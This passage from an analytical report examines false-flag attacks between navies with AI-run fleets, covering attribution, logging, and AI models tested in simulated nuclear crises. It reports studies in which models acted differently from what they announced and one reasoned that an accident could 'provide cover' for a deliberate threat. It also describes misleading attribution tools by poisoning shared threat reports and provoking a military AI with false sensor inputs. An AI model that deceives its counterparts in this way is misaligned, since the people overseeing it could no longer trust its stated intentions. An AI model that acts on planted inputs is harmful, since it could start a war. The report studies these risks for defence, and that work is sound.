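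The framed state also has reason to withhold its own files. Its fleet logs would show where its boats patrol, how they choose targets and which faults its engineers haven't fixed, and the navy asking to see them is the one it is in a dispute with. Attestation could show that nobody had edited the logs, but it would not make them safer to hand over. Neutral inspectors could examine them instead, if both governments trusted the same inspectors.

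Fingerprint tests involve a similar trade-off. If the struck state keeps its tests secret, a forger can't train a model to pass them, but no other government can check the results. If it publishes them, other governments can check the results, but a catalyst preparing the next attack could use the tests to train a model to pass them.

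## Does deception become easier once AI operates the forces?

If AI ran most of both fleets, the neighbour planning the harbour attack would gain some advantages and lose others. Whether deception became easier overall would depend largely on choices the two navies had made long before. Researchers have tested AI models on parts of the problem since 2025, but there is almost no public evidence about software that navies actually use.

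### Copying a fleet

A trained crew is hard to imitate. Impostors would have to handle their ships and talk on the radio like the framed navy's sailors, and a single captured impostor could expose the deception. Software is easier to imitate because a thief can copy it exactly. This is the best argument that AI helps a catalyst, although the closest public case, the theft of a drone's vision software, involved only one component.

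A thief who wants to imitate a rival's AI needs its instructions as well as the model, because both affect its behaviour. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to advise governments on nuclear policy. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country being advised and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons about 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one about a strategic nuclear strike, raised one model's rate by eight percentage points.

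*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision and varied only the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

A catalyst that stole the framed navy's model but guessed at its standing orders might stage an attack that the real fleet would never have made. The chance of such a mistake is a weak safeguard, because a spy who can copy the model can probably copy the orders too, and only the framed navy's own engineers would notice the difference.

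If both navies had built on the same downloadable model, the catalyst might not need to steal a model. Lohn similarly points out that if Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write their scripts, a script is poor evidence of which country used it. This would hinder a catalyst that wants the evidence to point to one country. It might not matter in the quarrel over the strait, because the struck state already has a suspect and needs only wreckage consistent with that suspicion.

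Models from different developers can be easy to tell apart on one task and impossible on another. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, and 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers about escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. The study did not compare two military systems built on the same base model, which is the relevant case here.

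An erratic AI also makes more kinds of attack believable as its own doing. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets chance affect the output, but a navy could remove much of that randomness.

A forger benefits if the framed navy's AI often malfunctions in bizarre ways, because bizarre behaviour is then weaker evidence of a staged attack. Suppose investigators consider a rogue AI and a staged attack equally likely before they examine how the boats moved, and that half of all staged attacks would include a certain bizarre manoeuvre. If the AI would make that manoeuvre in only one malfunction in 50, seeing it raises the probability of a staged attack to 96%. If the AI would make it in one malfunction in four, the probability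 rises only to 67%.

Randomness in the software also makes a framed navy's tests of its own AI less convincing, because two runs on the data from the night of the attack may end differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Fewer witnesses, more records

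The bomber arrested in Alexandria in 1954 and the Soviet pilot overheard in 1983 both gave secrets away, but an uncrewed boat carries nobody to arrest or overhear. If each person who knew about a plot had an independent 1% chance of exposing it within a year, a plot known to 200 people would have a 13% chance of staying secret that long, compared with 90% for a plot known to ten.

The framed state would lose witnesses as well, such as sailors who could swear they spent the night in port. Any plot would still involve some people, since somebody has to decide on the attack and prepare it. The argument is reasonable, but it extrapolates from cases involving people, and there is no public record of how long secrets about AI-run operations last.

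Machines can make up for missing witnesses by recording every order, sensor reading and action more precisely than a crew could remember them. But the suspect owns the record. Attestation would make tampering easier to detect, but investigators would still have to find the relevant part, which took Anthropic months after its models' January break-in. A navy might also choose to store less on its boats, because an enemy that captured one could read everything in its memory. There is strong evidence that machines can keep such logs, but we can only hope that a navy would open them to a rival in a crisis.

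Secrecy also helps protect a specialised military model on a closed network, because outsiders find it hard to study. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) writes that attacking a nuclear command system takes long reconnaissance, expertise in that particular system, rehearsals, and some idea of how the staff will react. Even the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare. His argument is convincing for nuclear command but less so for a patrol boat, because any passing ship can observe it.

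### Faster battles and faster investigations

If each navy's AI returned fire within seconds, the first exchange would be over before any investigator heard of it. AI could also speed up the investigation. Lohn suggests that it could piece together clues from large, complex sources, so that governments learned who attacked them soon enough to use the answer, rather than months or years later. An attacker's own AI might also help investigators, since Balassone and colleagues' agents kept one unusual habit under all five identities.

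These gains matter only if investigations speed up enough to keep pace with decisions. Cutting an investigation from thirty days to two would not help a government whose forces had gone from taking five days to decide to taking ten minutes. AI also can't speed up every step of an investigation. Divers still have to raise the wreckage, and a neighbouring government has to agree to hand over its radar data. Faster investigations and faster decisions are both forecasts so far, but investigators need a lot of cooperation from others, while forces can return fire without any.

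### AI tools that name the attacker

Generous and colleagues fear that AI could make confident attribution impossible. Launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics have meant that nobody could expect to get away with a nuclear attack on the United States. AI might change that, they argue, by producing weapons that are hard to trace or disinformation that hides the culprit. They give no data. In tests on hacking cases, AI tools have been better at naming ordinary attackers than at spotting impostors.

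Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested eight general-purpose models and seven cybersecurity models. The model that was best at attribution linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time. It also had the highest F1 score for detecting false flags, 0.68, while the weakest model scored 0.29. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false flags a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that scores 0.68 might miss about a third of false flags and be wrong in about a third of its alarms.

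The tool's alarms would be less reliable in real use if false flags are rarer there than in the test. Suppose half the test cases were false flags, and the tool missed about a third of them and raised an alarm on 32% of the honest cases. With the same error rates, if only 5% of real attacks were false flags, about nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. Investigators would soon learn to ignore the tool, which would help a catalyst.

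Meng and colleagues also found that some models failed because they treated a hacking tool used by many groups as the mark of one group, a mistake that a forger can easily exploit. Conflicting reports were the most common problem for general-purpose models, and a staged attack would produce many of them. Targeted corrections reduced the failures.

Earlier tests gave worse results. In *CyLens* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4o named the right attacker only 40% of the time, compared with 80% and 84% for two much smaller models built for the job. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Those models are now old. Overconfidence is the more worrying fault after a staged attack, because a minister under pressure may not ask how the tool reached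 its answer.

One remedy for false attribution, as with tools that identify AI models, is to let the tool return "unknown". Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, first tested a program that had to choose from a fixed set of groups. When given malware from a group outside that set, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan, the program attributed many of the samples to two suspected Russian groups. A government that trusted this result would have blamed the wrong country, even though nobody had planted a false clue.

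They then built a version that could abstain. In its hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups missing from its training data, and it abstained on 94% of those samples. It named a group for 70% of the samples from groups in its training data. When it named a group, it was right about 92% of the time. But in a smaller test, it abstained on only 53% of the samples from the suspected Pakistani group and assigned many of the rest to a Russian group.

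Abstaining protects better against an unfamiliar attacker than against a good impostor, because a program designed to resemble a known group's malware might lead the tool to give an answer. Williams and colleagues did not test planted clues.

A catalyst could also try to mislead the tools through what they read. *ARBITRA* (2026) concerns software that extracts hackers' techniques from written threat reports. It considers attackers who make such software accept techniques the evidence doesn't support, or miss ones it does support, for example by manipulating a shared collection of reports. The false clue would then never have been in the wreckage, so an analyst who went back to check would not find it there.

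### Provoking a real military AI

A catalyst can fool the framed state's real forces instead of imitating them. In this variation on the harbour case, the neighbour feeds false information to the AI that runs the framed navy's patrols instead of building boats. The AI detects an attack that isn't happening and fires on the other navy. Because the hulls, command credentials and hardware signatures are all genuine, every check designed to expose a forgery would confirm that the framed state's boats fired.

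The AI in this case really is rogue, but the attack is also catalytic. Investigators already know who fired, but they still need to find out what made the AI fire, and they can learn very little about that from the damage in the harbour.

Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. In one, a third party persuades a nuclear power that another is about to attack, though he notes that it is unclear why anyone would expect to benefit from such a war. He also compares the mad general in *Dr. Strangelove* to a hacker who fools loyal airmen into starting a nuclear war. An AI that faithfully follows its standing orders could be fooled in the same way.

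Lindsay thought non-state groups were unlikely to achieve much against nuclear command systems. Hacking has become easier since 2019, and a catalyst might be able to mislead a patrol boat's sensors without hacking anything, because they face the open sea. But it would have to predict how the AI would react. If the AI behaves erratically, a staged attack is more believable, but provoking a real one is less reliable. A catalyst could keep trying, but the navy might notice a series of strange readings.

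Lohn points out that hackers today often have to get past human operators to cause physical damage. The best-known example of such operators' value comes from a false alarm, not a hack. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the Korean airliner was lost, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch.

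Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, argue that Petrov could overrule the system because he knew how it worked and how it might fail. An official who sees a 94% launch probability from a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is in a much weaker position. They favour a rule called "default-to-delay", under which abnormal inputs automatically slow a system down. That would make provocation harder, but a rival planning a real attack could send abnormal inputs first to slow the defences.

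If the navy had logged only orders and actions, a provoked attack would look like an ordinary malfunction. The navy would also need the raw sensor data and a second source to check them against. If the AI recorded twenty approaching boats while a coastal radar on a separate network recorded empty water, something was wrong with the AI's inputs. Lindsay recommends audits, backup sensors and varied equipment for related reasons. Like the false alarm of 1983, the mismatch would not prove that anyone intended it. Investigators would have to find traces of the interference, perhaps inside the framed navy's networks, to identify a catalyst, and the framed state would be asking the country it had just fired on to trust that search.

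A state could also excuse a strike it ordered by claiming that someone fooled its AI. That claim is easier to check than a plain denial, provided the navy kept the AI's inputs and will show them.

No publicly known attack has worked this way. The nearest recent evidence concerns false information aimed at people. Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. They argue that such material could easily have prolonged the conflict, but they don't show that it changed any decision.

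### AI models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing how AI models handle an unintended attack. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time.

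Payne also programmed accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. They happened in 86% of the games. Payne writes that neither side could tell intended from unintended escalation, but under his rules the model that had the accident was told about it, while its rival saw only the action. Several models considered exploiting their rivals' ignorance. One reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat.

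A state whose AI had fired by mistake might face the same temptation. If the rival backed down, the state's leaders could keep quiet and accept the advantage, which would make a later confession harder to believe. The main text of Payne's paper illustrates these misreadings with quotations but does not report how often rivals recognised an accident, which would be the most useful figure here.

The models de-escalated after only 25% of their rivals' 268 nuclear-level actions. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with deadlines, where its median peak on Payne's scale was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games. The scale puts nuclear signalling at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time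 pressure may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but accidents twice raised its choices to that level.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study, from 2024, in which five models ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Some versions of the simulation began with a cyber attack. All five models escalated at first, in ways the researchers could not predict.

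The newer models that Jensen and colleagues tested were more restrained in single decisions. They recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. But no option let a model ask for more information, which is what a struck state most needs to do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

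None of these studies included a hidden third party that planted evidence. They also put chatbots in the role of national leaders or their advisers, whereas fleet software has a narrower task, fixed rules of engagement and officers who may overrule it. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so a high rate of nuclear threats might reflect the scenarios as much as the models. The results show that general-purpose models can misread one another and change their answers when somebody rewords the question, but not how often a fielded system would be deceived. A more useful simulation would give models and human officers the same ambiguous attack, let them wait for better evidence at some risk, and count how many waited.

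### Choices that help or hinder a catalyst

On today's evidence, AI-run forces make deception easier if navies adopt the choices in the middle column below, and may make it harder than it was with human crews if they adopt those in the right column.

| Choice | Helps a catalyst | Hinders a catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The navy keeps an editable record of orders and actions | The navy also records raw sensor data, signs everything and has a neutral body hold the means to check it |
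| Base model | Both fleets run versions of the same downloadable model | Each fleet has its own closed model, and a neutral body already holds a sample |
| Human review | The AI may open fire alone, or the reviewer sees only its conclusion | The reviewer has separate sensors and time to check them |
| Attribution tools | The tool must name somebody | The tool may answer "unknown", and analysts examine the original evidence |

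Logging probably matters most, because it is the only one of these choices that helps against both forged boats and a provoked AI. Separate models don't help against provocation, because it is the real fleet that fires.

The value of human review depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose a catalyst has a 30% chance of fooling the framed navy's AI. If the officer who must approve the shot sees the same false picture and approves 90% of the time, the provocation works 27% of the time. If separate sensors cut the officer's approval rate to 20%, it works 6% of the time. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't cover conventional patrol boats or ensure that the human has anything to check the AI against.

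Human review can also hurt the framed state. If everyone knows that its boats cannot fire without an officer's approval, a rogue AI becomes a poor explanation for the attack on the harbour. At the start of the investigation, the odds were 50% for an ordered attack, 30% for a rogue AI and 20% for a staging. If the rule makes a rogue AI a tenth as likely, the chance of a staging rises to 27%, but the chance of an ordered attack rises to 68%. A navy that requires human approval therefore needs signed records of what its officers approved, or the struck state may treat the rule as evidence that one of them approved the attack.

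## Would the two powers actually fight, and what would hold them back?

A staged attack starts a war only if the struck state's leaders decide to fight. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, made this point about accidental war in general. He argued that accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief can lead to war only by pushing frightened leaders into decisions that start one. Governments therefore have to prevent accidents and also arrange their forces so that nobody feels compelled to decide in a hurry.

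### When waiting is dangerous

Schelling thought the pressure to strike quickly came from a belief that whoever strikes first will do much better in the war. A government can wait for better evidence if it loses nothing by striking an hour later, but if it might lose its weapons in that hour, it is under great pressure to strike at once. It also knows that its rival is under the same pressure, so each may attack only because it expects the other to.

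Let *F* be the damage a country expects if it starts the war, *S* the damage if its rival strikes first, and *p* the chance that the rival is about to attack. If waiting does no harm when the rival stays peaceful, attacking looks like the lesser evil when

*F* < *pS*.

Suppose *S*, the damage from being struck first, is 100. If striking first would reduce the damage to 50, a government would attack once it thought a rival attack more likely than not. If striking first would reduce the damage only to 95, the government would have to be more than 95% sure that the rival was going to attack.

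Schelling's preferred remedy was weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in hardened silos or on submarines. A country with such weapons loses less if its rival strikes first, and the rival gains less by doing so, so both are more willing to wait. Because the country is more willing to wait, its rival also has less reason to fear a panicked attack, and *p* falls too.

Radars and satellites can also protect weapons by giving leaders time to launch them, but only if the leaders act on the warning within minutes. A country that relies on warning is an easier target for a catalyst, which needs to fool only its sensors. Schelling pointed out that the two kinds of protection compete for money, and that cutting budgets in the name of disarmament could make forces more prone to launch on a false alarm.

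In the quarrel over the strait, if both navies keep their uncrewed boats in crowded harbours, either could sink most of the other's fleet in a morning. Dispersing the boats would make striking first less tempting. It might also cause more collisions and lost contacts, but Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Bombers kept in the air may crash more often, but their owner is under less pressure to use them at the first alarm. Dispersal has another drawback for a navy worried about being framed, because the navy cannot quickly show an inspector all its boats if half are at sea.

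Leaders act on how much advantage they believe striking first would give them, and they may be wrong. AI Frontiers notes that before 1914, people thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. They actually favoured the defender, but the mistake still hurried governments into war. The article finds a similar belief about AI today.

### A deadly attack with no known author

RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise simulating a crisis in which the government does not know whom to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior US officials advising the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One group was all officials,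 and in another, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not learn who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories, and nobody knows why. RAND calls them rogue, but this report's term for them is an independent AI.

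All four groups discussed who was most likely to blame, and the response they favoured depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
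| An AI acting alone | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Partner whose help is urgent |

The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation against a runaway AI. Wrongly blaming China for the AI's actions could therefore turn the most useful partner into an enemy.

Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected each culprit or how sure they were. The exercise is good evidence that whom officials blame would affect how they respond, but it provides little evidence of how often they would blame the wrong party or go to war over it.

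Players who did not know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive responses, and towards preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive. They also worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. After a staged attack, the attacked state might put forces on alert only to discourage opportunists, but the framed state could easily mistake this for preparation for an attack.

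Nobody played the Chinese government, so no one could misread the American moves or respond to them. The scenario had no hidden third party planting evidence, and the second turn gave the players an answer they had no reason to doubt. The organisers also slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs. A closer test of a catalytic attack would leave the culprit unknown, let a second team play the accused government, and record how certain each team was when it acted.

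### What experiments say about uncertain blame

In a survey experiment reported in *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), members of the public read about attacks that differed in method, damage, certainty of attribution and how long they took to discover. Uncertain attribution and late discovery both reduced support for retaliation, whether the attack was physical or digital.

The scale of the damage made no clear difference to support for retaliation, which was high throughout. Earlier studies cited in the article had found that deaths did matter, so it would be rash to conclude that people would react to four dead sailors as they would to forty. If uncertainty and delay are what restrain the public, only uncertainty would do so after the harbour attack, because everyone would see the fire that night.

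Uncertainty may also restrain people less when the suspect is a rival. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between possible responses to cyberattacks. In a typical pair of cases, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence attributed one attack to China with 70% certainty and the other to Britain with 40% certainty. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but people gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. Party loyalty also affected the answers. Since a catalyst would normally frame a rival, public caution would be weakest in a catalytic attack, when the struck state most needed it.

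People can be surer whom to blame for an attack when their own country is the victim. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, showed 402 American adults a report of a fictional terrorist bombing with hundreds of casualties. In the report, intelligence agencies and the media thought a particular group had probably done it. In some versions the group claimed the attack, and in others nobody did. When nobody did, 51% of people who read that the bomb had hit their own country blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34% of those who read that it had hit another country. When the group claimed the attack, the difference disappeared.

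Anger seems to be part of the reason. A third of the people whose own country was the target said anger best described how they felt, compared with a fifth of the others. Anger accounted for about a quarter of the effect on blame. Pischedda and colleagues argue that angry people feel certain, look for less information and dismiss evidence that does not fit. They suggest that such people may also be too quick to reject the possibility of an accident.

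If real attacks have the same effect as in the experiment, an angry public already convinced that the rival meant to attack might not believe that the rival's AI had gone rogue. That could suit a third party that wants a war. But the experiment measured whom people blamed, not whether they would retaliate, and only about 100 people read each version.

The most detailed evidence on the choice of target comes from Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026). They gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. In different versions, the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either physical weapons or a cyberattack.

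Cadets chose an escalatory response to 40.7% of the cyberattacks but only 5.0% of the physical ones. The study's definition of escalation explains part of this gap. Answering a cyberattack with physical force counted as escalation, as did answering insurgents by attacking their sponsor. A physical attack by Iran's army was already at the top of the scale, so no response to it could count as escalation.

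But definition explains only part of the gap. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with the 43% that Sukin and Hedgecock would expect if they chose at random. After a physical attack by the same insurgents, only 9% escalated, compared with an expected 29%.

The cadets' choice of target is more relevant to a rogue AI. When Iran's army had attacked, 27% wanted a physical strike on Iran. When insurgents sponsored by Iran had attacked, only 7% did, even though 71% of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Several said that hitting the insurgents would discourage further attacks without starting a larger war.

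A rogue AI resembles a proxy in that its government can say it wasn't in control. If the comparison holds, officers might prefer to destroy the framed state's uncrewed boats and spare its ports and cities. But the comparison may fail because threats can deter insurgents but not malfunctioning software. The boats also belong openly to the state's navy, which makes them harder to disown than insurgents.

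Direct research on AI has not settled how much blame a government would bear. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studied how people in Britain and the United States judge the causes of harm when an AI is misused or pursues the wrong aims. Every scenario involved a general-purpose AI, and the paper leaves to later work how judgements change with the kind of AI or how autonomous it is. In the case of the boats in the harbour, those differences could decide whether the public blames an admiral or a fault.

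Retaliation against machines might be easier to contain. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) reports the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's conclusions from realistic crisis games with national security practitioners. Players who lost a drone were not very emotional about it and saw little need to weaken the rival's ability to attack again. This would not calm the leaders of the struck state, which lost forty sailors, but it might help the framed state tolerate the sinking of some empty boats in return. Generous and colleagues worry instead that governments may start fighting more readily when fewer people would die.

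### Would leaders check first?

Sceptics can point to a similar attack to the one on the harbour. In 2000 a boat packed with explosives rammed the American destroyer USS *Cole* in the port of Aden, Yemen, and killed sailors aboard. Pischedda and colleagues recount that the US government suspected al-Qaeda, but neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush retaliated, because they lacked firm proof of responsibility. A navy facing an equal would have even more reason to be careful. But the two powers are disputing a strait that either might seize the next day, and the United States faced no such pressure in its conflict with al-Qaeda.

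The longer record of accidents also favours the sceptics. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) notes that accidents have often increased tension between countries but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear-armed states spend heavily to reduce the risk. Healey and Jervis, in *The escalation inversion and other oddities of situational cyber stability* (2020), describe a similar debate about cyberattacks. Optimists observed that even attacks on hospitals, power grids and elections had not drawn an armed response, while pessimists replied that states were getting closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime, and might do so by mistake.

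Leaders are also reluctant to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers cites an American law that calls for a human in the loop and a Chinese command system that leaves the decision to the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for AI that would make nuclear decisions.

Those who expect leaders to act hastily usually worry about what happens before the decision. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems are beginning to influence whether and when states go to war. A president can keep full authority and still rely on a confidently worded AI summary that no one has time to check. AI Frontiers adds that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most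 dangerous options in the first days, then had time to drop them.

A government usually has about 15 to 30 minutes to check a missile warning and choose a response, and AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. The harbour attack would not create the same time pressure, because the fire has already happened and no missile is on its way. A government would rush mainly because it feared a second wave or the loss of its own fleet.

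Automatic retaliation would leave people no chance to hesitate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes MonsterMind, an American system revealed by a leak in 2014. The National Security Agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and it reportedly might one day strike back without human involvement. If several countries had such systems, an accident could grow into a war before anyone intervened. A third party could also exploit a single system by attacking through another state's servers, as the hacking group Turla did with Iranian ones. The system would then strike the framed state within seconds.

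Generous and colleagues fear that AI could escalate a minor clash into a major war without the usual steps in between. Their concern is a forecast, while the sceptics can cite past events. But in those events people had time to ask questions, and an enemy was rarely trying to mislead them.

The sceptics have the stronger case about nuclear war, because one staged attack on a harbour is unlikely to make leaders use weapons they have spent decades guarding against misuse. Their case is weaker for a first exchange of conventional fire, since patrol boats lack those safeguards and may already have standing permission to shoot back. Once two fleets have fired on each other, it matters less who began it, because each government has its own deaths or other losses to answer for. A third party trying to start a war may therefore need only to provoke that first exchange.

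### Time to decide

The most direct way to reduce the danger of haste is to make delay safe. A navy can disperse its boats, keep some in reserve, and require a second source of information before it fires at anything other than an immediate threat. Schelling would add reliable communications, because a government that may lose contact with its forces has a reason to give them orders early.

Leaders also need something to do while they wait. A report on a series of cyber crisis exercises (The Republic of Agora, 2025) found that uncertainty about the attacker made responses slower and more tentative. Players disliked this, and one explained, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." The RAND players found a partial answer in steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and preparing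 to disable dangerous robots. A navy that had been attacked could similarly close its harbours, move its ships apart and put guns on the breakwater without threatening anyone.

A government could commit itself to such a pause before any crisis. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender deters attacks better if it can commit to a response in advance, though that does not always mean promising to retaliate more after every sign of an attack. They also warn that insisting on too much certainty weakens deterrence. A rival planning a real strike would benefit if the defender had promised to do nothing until it had no doubts.

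If the two powers hold back, the catalyst's simplest option is to attack again. In the RAND exercise, the mere possibility of further attacks pushed players towards force, and an actual second attack would be much harder to ignore. But each attack leaves more wreckage for investigators to examine and adds to the risk of exposure. If they had an independent 10% chance of exposing the catalyst after each attack, their overall chance of doing so after three attacks would be about 27%.

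If a state publicly announced the length of its pause, a third party planning a false-flag attack would also know how long its deception had to last. Seventy-two hours might be enough to count boats and collect radar tracks, but not to expose a forgery as careful as the one in the 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack. The state could avoid this by announcing that it will wait but not for how long.

### Direct contact

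A call to the accused government can help prevent a war even if it doesn't establish who caused the attack. Schelling suggested that after an accident, or possible mischief by a third party, Washington and Moscow might not be able to establish what had happened, but could still verify that neither was reacting as if a war had started. That is much easier to establish, because a framed government knows within minutes whether it has ordered its missiles to prepare for launch, while it may need weeks to find out whether its software failed.

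The three largest military powers have several agreements that would help with parts of this.

| Countries | What they agreed | Use after a staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | A hot line (1963), notice of certain nuclear incidents (1971) and risk reduction centres (1987) | Fast messages, but the duties to report concern nuclear risks |
| United States and Russia | Rules for encounters between their navies (1972) | A habit of contact between naval officers |
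| United States and China | Voluntary notice of major military activities and rules for encounters at sea and in the air (2014) | Some shared procedures, but no duty to explain an attack |
| China and Russia | Notice of ballistic missile launches (2009) | Little, unless the staged attack involves missiles |
| United States and China | Humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Reassurance about nuclear launch, but not about boats |

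Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers suggests that this was easy to agree to because neither leader would ever have considered the alternative. The agreement rules out one way for a war to start, but a government whose conventional AI had apparently attacked someone could keep the agreement and still have no explanation to offer for the attack.

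All four RAND groups thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a runaway AI, and that setting up a back channel to Beijing on the subject in advance would help. Officials who had already discussed how such an AI might behave would not have to start with definitions during a crisis. One group also pointed out that the AI might control much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk.

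A catalyst could try to cut the hotline or send a false message on it, but the framed state may do more damage through an honest mistake. If its leaders promise on the first night that all their boats are safely in port, then find that two are missing because of a storm, the correction will seem like an admission of guilt. Their first message should contain only what they have checked. In a double-sided attack, both governments would use the hotline to complain and deny everything. They could still tell each other which of their forces were on alert, and each could partly check the other's account by satellite.

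Calming the crisis is harder once both sides are on alert. Schelling saw that whichever side relaxes first becomes vulnerable to the other, so the two have to step down together. He wanted governments to work out a schedule for this beforehand. Each navy might bring a quarter of its boats into port every twelve hours while the other watched. A third party trying to provoke a war would have a strong reason to strike partway through, when each side would take any attack as proof that the other had used the truce to prepare. The schedule should therefore include a plan for responding to an attack, starting with a pause in which neither side sends its boats back out.

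### Joint investigation

Neutral investigators may judge the evidence more calmly than the victim. The gap between 51% and 34% in Pischedda and colleagues' experiment arose among people who had read the same information, so better intelligence might not remove it. Governments also disagreed after unclaimed attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019. The United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany thought the evidence insufficient, despite American efforts to persuade them.

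A joint inquiry also needs more than a general offer like Iran's after the attack in Kuwait. Schelling proposed keeping a small group of observers ready who, in an emergency, would go where the host invited them and report truthfully to their own government. He thought countries trapped in a dangerous standoff might briefly accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, if the other side accepted them too.

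In the strait case, observers could count the boats in both navies' ports and stay to watch them. If a third wave of boats attacked while the framed state's whole fleet was in harbour under observation, the attack would almost certainly have come from someone else. The catalyst would therefore have to stop its attacks or expose its own involvement.

But the neighbouring country that staged the attacks might be happy to stop, because with both fleets in port it would have the strait to itself, which may be all it wanted. To prevent that, the two navies could leave a few crewed ships on patrol, each carrying an officer from the other side.

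The neighbour could also offer to help with the inquiry. It may own the nearest coastal radar, employ experts who know the boats, and seem the obvious neutral host. Investigators should treat its data like any other witness's and check them against tracks from instruments it does not control. If it is not invited, it could leak selected findings to the press so that the struck state's public makes up its mind before the inquiry ends. The two governments could limit that damage by jointly publishing basic facts as they establish them, starting with how many boats each navy can account for.

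To wait for an inquiry, a government must also trust the other not to destroy evidence in the meantime. Sealed copies of the fleet logs, held by a third party from the first day, would help even if the framed state did not let anyone open them until later.

### Agreed notice of AI incidents

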